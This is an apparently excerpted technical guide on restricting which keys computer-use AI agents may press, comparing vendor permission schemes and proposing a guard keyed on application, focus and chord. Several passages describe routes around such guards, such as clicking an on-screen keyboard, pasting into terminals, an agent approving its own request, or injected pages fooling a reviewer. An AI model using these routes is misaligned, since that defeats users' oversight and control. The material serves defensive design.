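Enter inside a field is the hardest case. The version above blocks it, which prevents accidental submissions but also stops the agent from starting a new paragraph. A developer could allow Enter only in multi-line fields, but the agent could then send messages in many chat programs. Either version has to treat line breaks in typed text as Enter.

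The rule doesn't restrict what the agent types. Some fields act on text without Enter, such as those on a settings page that saves every change. An agent can also still put private information into a form that the user later submits.

An on-screen keyboard also lets an agent bypass a guard that checks only key actions in the harness, because the guard treats a click on the keyboard's Enter key as an ordinary click. The developer has to turn the keyboard off or block clicks on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), in its test instructions for an Android agent, tells the model to edit text only with the typing action and not to use the on-screen keyboard.

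### How often people and agents press other keys

How much the rule hinders people and agents depends on how much of their work uses the keys it blocks. The A11y-CUA dataset is the most detailed source on this. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each attempted the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows, 12 in each of five categories: web browsing, system operations, document editing, media, and work across several applications. The recordings cover 40.4 hours and 158,325 events.

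Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with mouse and keyboard and once with the keyboard alone. The table shows averages per task.

| | Sighted people | Blind or low-vision people | Claude, mouse and keyboard | Claude, keyboard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse actions | 51.9 | 0 | 37.6 | Not allowed |
| Character keys | 14.6 | 36.1 | 44.6 | 125.6 |
| Arrow keys and Tab | 5.5 | 129.6 | 22.5 | 77.9 |
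| Shortcuts with a modifier | 0.8 | 13.6 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Tasks completed | 99.1% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 41.7% |

With a mouse available, Claude completed 78.3% of the tasks without using any shortcuts. It clicked menu items and toolbar buttons instead, and typed out long web addresses that sighted people usually copied and pasted. A ban on shortcuts alone would therefore not have hindered this agent on these tasks. The recorder registered shortcuts from the keyboard-only agent, so the lack of shortcuts here probably isn't a recording error.

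The text-field rule blocks more than shortcuts. Arrow keys and Tab made up a third of Claude's keypresses, and the rule would have blocked many of them. The table's three rows of keys add up to almost all keyboard actions, so Enter, Escape and Delete either fall into one of those rows or weren't counted. The dataset's published averages therefore don't show how often Claude relied on Enter, which is probably the most harmful key to block.

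MAP provides a closer estimate for people. In an analysis of 30 of the 60 tasks, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that 81.9% of sighted people's keypresses typed text. Keypresses were 28.0% of their actions, so keypresses that did something else were about 5% of all actions, which is roughly the share the rule would have affected, apart from shortcuts, which MAP counts separately. Among blind people, 75.6% of keypresses were for navigation. A guard should therefore apply the rule to the agent's input and never to the user's keyboard. The rule is also unsuitable for an agent that works without a mouse, for example to demonstrate a task to a screen-reader user.

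Other counts vary widely:

- *EntWorld* (2026) reports agent runs on 1,756 tasks in business web applications. Key presses were 15 of about 11,600 actions, or 0.1%, while clicks were 74.5%. The tasks only involved looking up information, and a typing action may include an Enter that the count doesn't show.
- *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) uses recordings of office work. In a sample of 1,550 actions, 7.2% were special keys or shortcuts, 8.7% were text entry and 70.8% were clicks.
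- *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) counts 771,945 events in 154 hours of recorded computer use. Single keys were 18.0% of them and shortcuts 0.3%.

The recordings in VideoAgentTrek come from a larger collection of 41,428 tasks, described in *OpenCUA* (2025). *OpenCUA* reports that clicks were the most common action on macOS, Windows and Ubuntu, but that shortcuts were more common on macOS than on the other two. *MyPCBench* (2026) gave six models the same 184 tasks and the same tools, and found that model families used the tools in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided shortcuts, but a developer can't assume that another model will.

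### Agents with fewer keys or no mouse

Nobody appears to have published a test of one agent on the same desktop tasks with and without the text-field rule. CSAgent's loss of utility came from rules on an application's functions, not from limits on keys. Several experiments changed an agent's input in other ways, and each gives a little evidence of how much utility an agent would likely lose under the text-field rule.

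#### Keyboard-only agents

In the A11y-CUA tests, Claude's success rate fell from 78.3% to 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard, even though it was allowed 100 steps instead of 50. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 20% to zero. It often pressed Alt+Tab repeatedly without finding the right window.

This is almost the opposite of the text-field rule, which takes away keys and leaves the mouse. The result suggests that these agents depended heavily on the mouse, which is mildly encouraging for a rule that preserves it. But the keyboard-only agent also used a screen reader and was told to help a blind user, so the missing mouse may not explain the whole drop. In a third condition, Claude kept both mouse and keyboard but saw only part of a magnified screen. Its success rate fell to 28.3%, so restricting what an agent sees can apparently hurt performance more than taking away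 its mouse.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also gave the keyboard-only agent a list of useful shortcuts for each task. They report a small improvement of 16.66%, with high variability. This is their closest test of the value of shortcuts, and it applies to an agent that couldn't click on a menu instead.

After a dialog opened, the keyboard-only agent often kept sending commands to the wrong application. The text-field rule would have blocked most of those keys. However, the agents also tended to complete every step except the last, such as clicking Save or Apply. If the rule means an agent must click Save after typing a name instead of pressing Enter, it adds a separate step where these agents most often stopped too early.

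#### Google's phone tests

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone apps, without eight of the model's standard actions, including `key_combination`. It also added actions for opening an app, pressing and holding, and returning to the home screen. When it ran Claude on the same benchmark, it told the model not to use the `key` or `hold_key` actions.

These tests are weak evidence for desktops. Google removed the actions to suit a phone, where few apps depend on keyboard shortcuts, and it didn't rerun the benchmark with them restored. The actions it added made up for some of the loss, and Gemini could still press Enter through its typing action.

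#### Agent S

In *Agent S*, Agashe, Han and colleagues (2024) limited the agent to 11 named actions, one per step, instead of letting it use arbitrary code. They argued that code "compromises safety and precision" because a block of code can perform several actions before the agent sees the result of the first.

On 65 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an agent with this interface solved eight and the baseline solved seven. A one-task difference is too small to show a benefit, and the interface also changed how the agent read the screen. Agent S kept a `hotkey` action, so the test doesn't show the effect of losing shortcuts. Its `type` action is still a useful model for the text-field rule because it names the field that should receive the text, so a guard can check that the field is editable before the harness focuses it.

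### What extra steps do to the success rate

Longer routes make a task more likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If losing shortcuts stretches it to 30 steps, it succeeds 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that failures are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the extra steps would cause fewer failed tasks than calculated. But the added steps may be harder than average. Even replacing one shortcut with one click can make an agent less reliable, because the agent has to click the right position on the screen.

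The estimated increase from 20 to 30 steps is also pessimistic. It assumes that five of the original 20 steps were shortcuts and that each took three clicks to replace. In Desktop-Delta Bench's recordings, only 7.2% of actions were special keys or shortcuts. At that rate, if each took three clicks to replace, a 20-step task would grow to about 23 steps and its success rate would fall from 67% to 63%.

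Shortcuts can save much more than the average on some tasks. MAP's analysis includes three screen-reader users who converted a spreadsheet to another format. One opened the Save As dialog with F12 and needed 42 actions for the whole job, another used Alt+F and then A and needed 70, and the third went through the menu item by item and needed 100. An agent with a mouse could click Save As directly, so losing shortcuts would add fewer actions for it than for these users, but it would still need more steps than pressing F12.

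Long tasks are more sensitive to a given percentage increase in steps. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. An agent that is 98% reliable per step would complete a 250-step task only 0.6% of the time. According to *CUAWright* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.6% of 105 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so it must be more than 98% reliable per step or recover from many of its errors. Under the same assumptions, 10% more steps would reduce its completion rate from 27.6% to about 24%, and 50% more would reduce it to about 14%.

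A developer can replace these estimates with a measurement by running the agent on its usual tasks twice, once with the rule and once without, and recording successes, steps and refused keys. The step limit should be generous in both runs, because an agent that finds a slower but workable route may otherwise run out of steps and count as a failure.

### Replacing the lost keys

An agent can replace many of the lost keys with clicks. The harness can also offer dedicated tools that each perform one operation, such as saving a document. Agent S already had two such tools, one for switching applications and one for storing text for later use.

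| Lost input | Replacement | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter to submit a form | Click on the submit button, or a submit tool | Submission, with a target the guard can check | With clicks alone, forms that have no button |
| Enter for a new line | Line breaks inserted as text | Paragraphs in most fields | Editors that respond only to keypresses |
| Tab | Click on the next field | Moving through a form in the same number of steps | Controls that are hard to find on the screen |
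| Ctrl+S | File menu, or a save tool | Saving | Programs with neither a menu item nor a tool |
| Ctrl+C and Ctrl+V | Context menu, or a tool that stores text | Copying text between programs | With a text tool, formatting and images |
| Alt+Tab | Taskbar, or a tool that switches programs | Changing windows | Full-screen programs that hide the taskbar, if there is no tool |
| Escape | Click on Cancel or Close | Leaving most dialogs | Pages and menus without a visible way out |
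| Arrow keys | Clicks and drags | Choosing from lists and moving sliders | Fine adjustments and many games |

Menu clicks need no new software, but agents often struggle to find commands in menus. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) calls this problem "hidden operation blindness" and reports a rate of 67.1% on OSWorld, where many commands are in menus, ribbons or shortcuts. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind users, attributes 24.6% of GPT-5's failures to actions that didn't match what was on the screen. These errors were frequent in Word and Excel, where the right control may be on a ribbon tab that isn't open. When asked to password-protect a document, the model looked under Home for a command that was under Review.

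Telling the agent where to click may save time without raising its success rate much. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions, including menu paths, for 176 tasks. Average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. The model still had to find each control and keep track of a long sequence of steps.

Dedicated tools avoid the search. They also make actions easier for the guard to check, because a call to `submit_form` names the operation and can name the form. The best evidence that such tools help comes from tests on phones. In *MAS-Bench* (2025), an agent with 88 predefined routines that skip several screens completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for an agent without them. *MAS-Bench* calls these routines "shortcuts", but they aren't keyboard shortcuts. The result suggests that a good set of tools could help an agent more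 than losing keys hurts it, though nobody has shown this on a desktop. Each tool also needs its own check, because a save tool can overwrite the wrong file just as Ctrl+S can.

Some developers may prefer to give the agent a command line, where one command can replace many keypresses and clicks. In CUAWright's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used no simulated mouse or keyboard input on 30 of the 105 tasks and completed 10 of them (33%). It mixed commands with simulated input on the other 75 and completed 19 (25%). *CUAWright* describes the command-line-only runs as significantly better, but the two groups contained different tasks, and the difference is small for so few tasks. Command-line access also undermines the text-field rule, because a command can delete a file or send a request without any keypress for the guard to check. An agent with this access needs separate restrictions on its commands.

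## How current products restrict the keyboard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly restrict their agents by application or by type of action, and rarely by individual key. The companies differ in who sets the limit and in how much of the keyboard the agent can use once an application or action is allowed.

### Anthropic's levels by application

When Claude first needs a program on the user's computer, it has to ask for approval. The request also shows how much control Claude will have in that program. Anthropic fixes this level by category of application, and users can't change it. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the guide to the coding part of its desktop app, lists the levels:

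- **View only**, for browsers and trading platforms. Claude can see the program in screenshots.
- **Click only**, for terminals and code editors. Claude can click and scroll, "but not type or use keyboard shortcuts".
- **Full control**, for everything else. Claude can click, drag, type and use keyboard shortcuts.

The click-only description doesn't mention single keys such as Enter or Escape. Anthropic presumably blocks them too, because Enter could run a command already typed at the prompt. A developer who copies this design should state the rule for single keys.

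Clicks alone can still be enough to run code in these programs. Many code editors have a Run button. Claude might also copy a command in a text editor, where it has full control, and then choose Paste from a terminal's menu. Some terminals run pasted text immediately if it ends with a line break. Anthropic doesn't say whether it blocks this, but the approval request shows the user whether Claude needs clipboard access.

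The two lower levels also steer Claude towards a separate command-line tool for running commands, and towards a Chrome extension or the app's own browser for operating web pages. With view-only access, Claude can therefore still type into web pages, but it does so through tools that work with the page itself, where a guard can look up the focused field.

Most programs, including mail programs, fall under full control, which permits both typing a draft and pressing Ctrl+Enter to send it. To prevent unwanted emails, Anthropic relies on Claude's training and on checks of its actions. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the help page for the part of the app that does office work, warns that these safeguards aren't perfect. It is stricter about finance than the coding guide, listing trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default.

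#### Effects on a denied application

Users can add apps to a denylist, which stops Claude from interacting with them directly. Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a denied app through an allowed one. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

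Keys can have the same effect. Enter may open a focused link, and a hotkey may start a command in a program that the user hasn't approved. Claude Code hides other programs' windows while Claude works, so a keypress is less likely to reach them by mistake, but a hidden program's hotkeys can still work.

On macOS 15 or later, Cowork works in background windows by default. It doesn't take over the user's keyboard, and it generally waits while the user is typing. A modifier key the user is holding should therefore be less likely to combine with a key the agent presses.

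### Applications that Codex can't operate

OpenAI's Codex, which became part of the ChatGPT desktop app in an update (OpenAI, *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*), asks the user to approve each program before operating it. Even with approval, Codex cannot operate terminal apps or itself because, according to OpenAI, automating them "could bypass Codex security policies".

For a terminal, these are the sandbox and approval settings for shell commands. The danger in operating Codex itself is probably that the agent could approve its own requests, for instance by pressing Enter on a focused "Allow" button. Codex also can't sign in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

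OpenAI's restriction on terminals is stricter than Anthropic's because it blocks clicks as well as keystrokes. But OpenAI names only terminal apps, while Anthropic also restricts code editors, many of which contain a terminal. OpenAI describes no limit on individual keys in programs that the user approves, though Codex may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action.

Companies can set further rules. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator chooses Allow or Block as the default for applications and then adds exceptions. If several rules match, Block takes precedence. For many Windows programs, a rule has to specify the verified publisher and product, not just a file name, so renaming a program doesn't get around it. Websites have similar rules, with separate settings for uploads and downloads, but none of the settings listed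 in the document concerns keys.

### Excluded actions and safety decisions

Developers who build their own agents can withhold whole actions from the model. If they exclude all four of Gemini 3.x's key actions, the agent can still press Enter through `type`. If they also exclude `type`, the agent can't enter text at all. To allow text without Enter, the harness has to block both `press_enter` and line breaks.

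Anthropic offers the same kind of choice for each of the 17 tools in its developer interface. A developer can withhold `key` and `hold_key`, but there is no setting to withhold Enter and keep Tab. Without those two tools, Claude could still hold a modifier such as Ctrl during mouse actions. Withholding `key` also has a drawback, because Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to use keyboard shortcuts when it struggles with dropdown menus and scrollbars.

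As a further check, Google's service attaches safety decisions to the actions that remain. Seven policy categories, including payments, communication, new accounts and changes to data, determine when an action needs confirmation. Developers can turn off some categories, but Google warns that the service may still request confirmation.

These categories describe effects, so they could apply to pressing Enter as well as to clicking "Pay". However, the service has to recognise when pressing Enter will make a payment, and Google gives no figures on how often it succeeds.

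A harness can also ignore the decision. In Google's sample code, the confirmation function prints a message and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. OpenAI's computer tool has similar safety checks, and the starter program in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges all of them automatically. Steel tells developers to have a person approve each check in real use. If developers copy either sample unchanged, the agent will continue without the user's approval.

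#### What "before clicking" leaves out

Google also publishes sample instructions that developers can give to Gemini. They tell the model to enter all the necessary information first, then ask the user before taking the final, irreversible action, such as clicking "Send", "Submit", "Confirm Purchase" or "Share". Two longer examples, about sending money and posting a message, also tell the model to stop before clicking the final button.

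The general phrase "final, irreversible action" covers pressing Enter to submit a form, but the instructions never mention Enter. They also tell the model to keep acting unless a listed exception applies. A model could therefore treat Enter as the last step in filling in a field and submit the form without asking.

Gemini's `type` action can enter the last piece of information and press Enter in one step, which makes it more likely that the model will submit something without the user's confirmation. Google's instructions call for confirmation between those two events, but the model can't ask in the middle of an action. A developer could add this sentence: "Before any click, keypress or line break that may send, submit, buy or share something, ask the user." The instructions could also require the model to type the final field without `press_enter`. The harness should still enforce both rules.

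OpenAI bases its confirmation rules on what an action does, whatever input the agent uses. It tells developers to ask for confirmation immediately before "sending, posting, submitting" or deleting something. It also counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. A page can send each character to a server as the agent types it, so a confirmation before Enter may come too late to protect a password or an identity number.

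### No published list of keys

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish a general list of permitted or forbidden keys for their agents. The table shows how much of the keyboard each design leaves available.

| Product | Unit of restriction | What remains of the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's desktop app | Category of application | No typing or shortcuts in browsers, trading platforms, terminals and code editors; typing and shortcuts elsewhere |
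| Codex | Application | No input to terminals or Codex; no stated limit on keys in approved programs |
| Gemini for developers | Type of action | Whatever the developer doesn't exclude; `type` can still press Enter |
| Claude for developers | Type of action | Whatever the developer doesn't withhold; `type` can still contain line breaks |
| OpenAI's `computer` tool | The developer's own checks | Whatever the harness accepts |

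In Microsoft's Azure guide to OpenAI's computer-use model, the developer's code also carries out the typing and clicks, so the developer can put a keystroke guard in the same place.

The closest thing to a key allowlist is in OpenAI's sample programs, such as the desktop demonstration with its one fixed note. In another sample, the agent fills in a form for a visitor badge. The model can only read the page, type and click. A check before each action allows it only to type "Mira" in the name field and click "Create badge". The harness enters the name by setting the field's content directly, so the agent cannot press Enter.

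Keystroke lists suit a single known task, but a product for general use has to work with thousands of programs. An application is much easier to identify than the effect of a key combination, and users can understand a question about whether Claude may use their mail program. But approval by application is coarse. Once a user approves the mail program, the approval covers both writing a draft and sending it.

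### A rule for application, focus and chord

A guard can be more precise if it considers the application, the focus and the chord together. In the version below, the developer has tested the task's programs and recorded what each permitted chord does in each one.

```
decide(app, focus, chord):
    if app is not approved for this task:        refuse
    if app is a terminal or code editor:         refuse
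    effect = effects[app, focus, chord]
    if effect is not listed:                     refuse
    if effect is outside the user's request:     refuse
    if effect is easy to reverse
       and affects nobody else:                  allow
    otherwise:                                   ask
```

`app` is the program that will receive the chord, or the website if that program is a browser. `focus` describes the focused control and anything else that changes the chord's effect, such as a form's default button or the files selected in a list. One entry can cover all ordinary characters in a text field.

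The last two lines follow the approach in OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes the safeguards for an earlier browser agent. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In its example of buying shoes, the agent searches the web and goes to the checkout page, and the purchase requires a safeguard.

The table applies the rule to five keypresses.

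| Keypress | Application and focus | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Online shop; search box in a form whose default button is "Search" | Loads a page of results | Allow |
| Enter | Same shop; card-number field in a form whose default button is "Pay" | Makes a payment the user requested | Ask |
| Ctrl+Enter | Gmail; message field, when the user asked only for a draft | Sends the email | Refuse |
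| Delete | File Explorer; three selected files on a network drive, when the user asked for a clean-up | Deletes the files permanently | Ask |
| Enter | Terminal; command line | Runs the command | Refuse |

The first two keypresses have the same key, website and type of control, and differ only in the default button. If the website doesn't use a real form, the guard can't find that button, so the entry doesn't match and the guard blocks Enter. The agent can then click "Search" or "Pay" instead, and an element-level check can evaluate the click.

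The rule refuses unlisted chords instead of asking the user about them. A refusal usually adds one step for the agent, while a question interrupts the user. The harness should return a message such as "Enter is unavailable here; click the button instead". Without one, the agent may keep trying the same key.

The confirmation prompt for the payment should name the shop, the amount and the card, because "Allow Enter?" would give the user too little information. OpenAI advises that a confirmation explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. After the user answers, the guard has to check the focus and the form again. In its sample instructions, Google similarly tells the model to get the latest screen after a confirmation.

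Some products would refuse the payment outright. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases even if the user permits them. The desktop app's guide is less strict, saying that Claude won't buy anything in its built-in browser without the user's input.

If the three files were on a local disk, Delete would normally move them to the Recycle Bin, and the rule would allow it. Under OpenAI's stricter guidance, the agent asks before deleting any local data. A developer can get the same result by classifying every deletion as hard to reverse.

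#### Where the rule can fail

The entries in `effects` need the same upkeep as any list of shortcuts, so the rule suits an agent that works repeatedly in a few programs better than one that visits unfamiliar websites.

On an unfamiliar site, a developer might allow Enter in a form that uses the `get` method, which websites conventionally use for searches. But a malicious page could label a field "Search" and attach any code to Enter, so a developer who wants protection from such pages also needs an effect-level control.

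The rule also needs to determine what the user requested. This is easiest if the user grants permissions before the task starts, such as "edit drafts" without "send email". If a language model infers the permissions from the user's request, the guard will repeat that model's mistakes. The three inputs don't include the text itself, so the guard needs a separate check before the agent types sensitive data.

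### The price of asking

A simpler guard would prompt the user at every Enter. If a share *c* of the presses has consequences, this guard makes (1 − *c*)/*c* needless prompts for each useful one. That is seven if one press in eight has consequences, and 19 if one in twenty does.

A rule that recognises harmless presses can remove many of these prompts. If five of the seven harmless presses are in search boxes and multi-line fields that the rule covers, the guard prompts three times instead of eight, and one of those three prompts matters.

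The number of prompts affects safety as well as convenience, because users who see too many tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give no figures for this in their guides, so the size of the effect in these products is unknown. Some of their design choices suggest that they consider frequent prompts a problem. OpenAI tells developers to let the agent finish as much safe work as possible before asking for confirmation, and to combine several imminent, well-defined actions into one request. Anthropic offers one mode with fewer prompts and another with none.

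Showing fewer prompts could be safer if users then read more of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose users read 50% of prompts when a guard shows one at every Enter, but 90% when it shows one only for actions it classifies as consequential. The first guard gives users a real chance to stop 50% of unwanted payments. If the second detects 95% of payments, it gives them that chance for about 86% (0.95 × 0.90). At these reading rates, the selective guard is safer if it detects at least 56% of payments. If users read every prompt carefully, a prompt at every Enter would be safer.

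Saved approvals reduce the number of prompts, but they can cover too much. Claude's Chrome extension lets users always allow actions on a website, and Anthropic warns that Claude may then take unintended actions across that site. The extension still prompts the user before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. In OpenAI's browser feature, an ordinary website approval lasts for one reply or one conversation. A keystroke guard should save each approval for a particular combination of application, focus and chord, so that always allowing Enter in a shop's search box doesn't also allow it in the payment form.

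### Automatic reviewers

Software can also approve some actions in place of the user. In the Chrome extension's automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety before taking it, such as whether it would leak data or follow a prompt injection. If the review blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at each step. Anthropic says it tested the review with outside security experts who tried to get dangerous actions past it, but gives no success rate. It recommends close supervision or manual approval when money, messages or important files are involved.

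The extra checks use more of a subscriber's allowance. OpenAI says its automatic review covers eligible browser actions and is free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account. Administrators can turn the review off for particular websites, and it can't override a company's access restrictions.

Anthropic lets users of the Chrome extension skip all approvals, in which case nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. In the built-in browser of its coding app, Anthropic runs classifiers over Claude's clicks and typing on external websites in every mode, even when the user bypasses permission prompts. If a classifier flags an action, the app asks the user about it.

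Suppose an agent presses Enter 800 times, and 100 of those presses have consequences. If a reviewer approves 90% of the harmless presses and refers 95% of the consequential ones to the user, the user gets 70 needless prompts and 95 useful ones, or 165 in total instead of 800. Five consequential presses go ahead without a prompt.

These percentages are also invented, and an average error rate could be misleading under attack, because someone who finds a page that deceives the reviewer can reuse it. A reviewer that reads the same page as the agent may be vulnerable to the same injected text. The reviewer also has to predict what Enter will do, so it should receive the focused control, the default button and the proposed key along with the screenshot.

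A developer could apply the rule first and send only the cases marked `ask` to a reviewer. The user should still decide about payments, messages and deletions, which OpenAI says an agent should always confirm at the moment of action. The reviewer can handle less serious cases, such as pressing Enter to save a changed setting in a web application.
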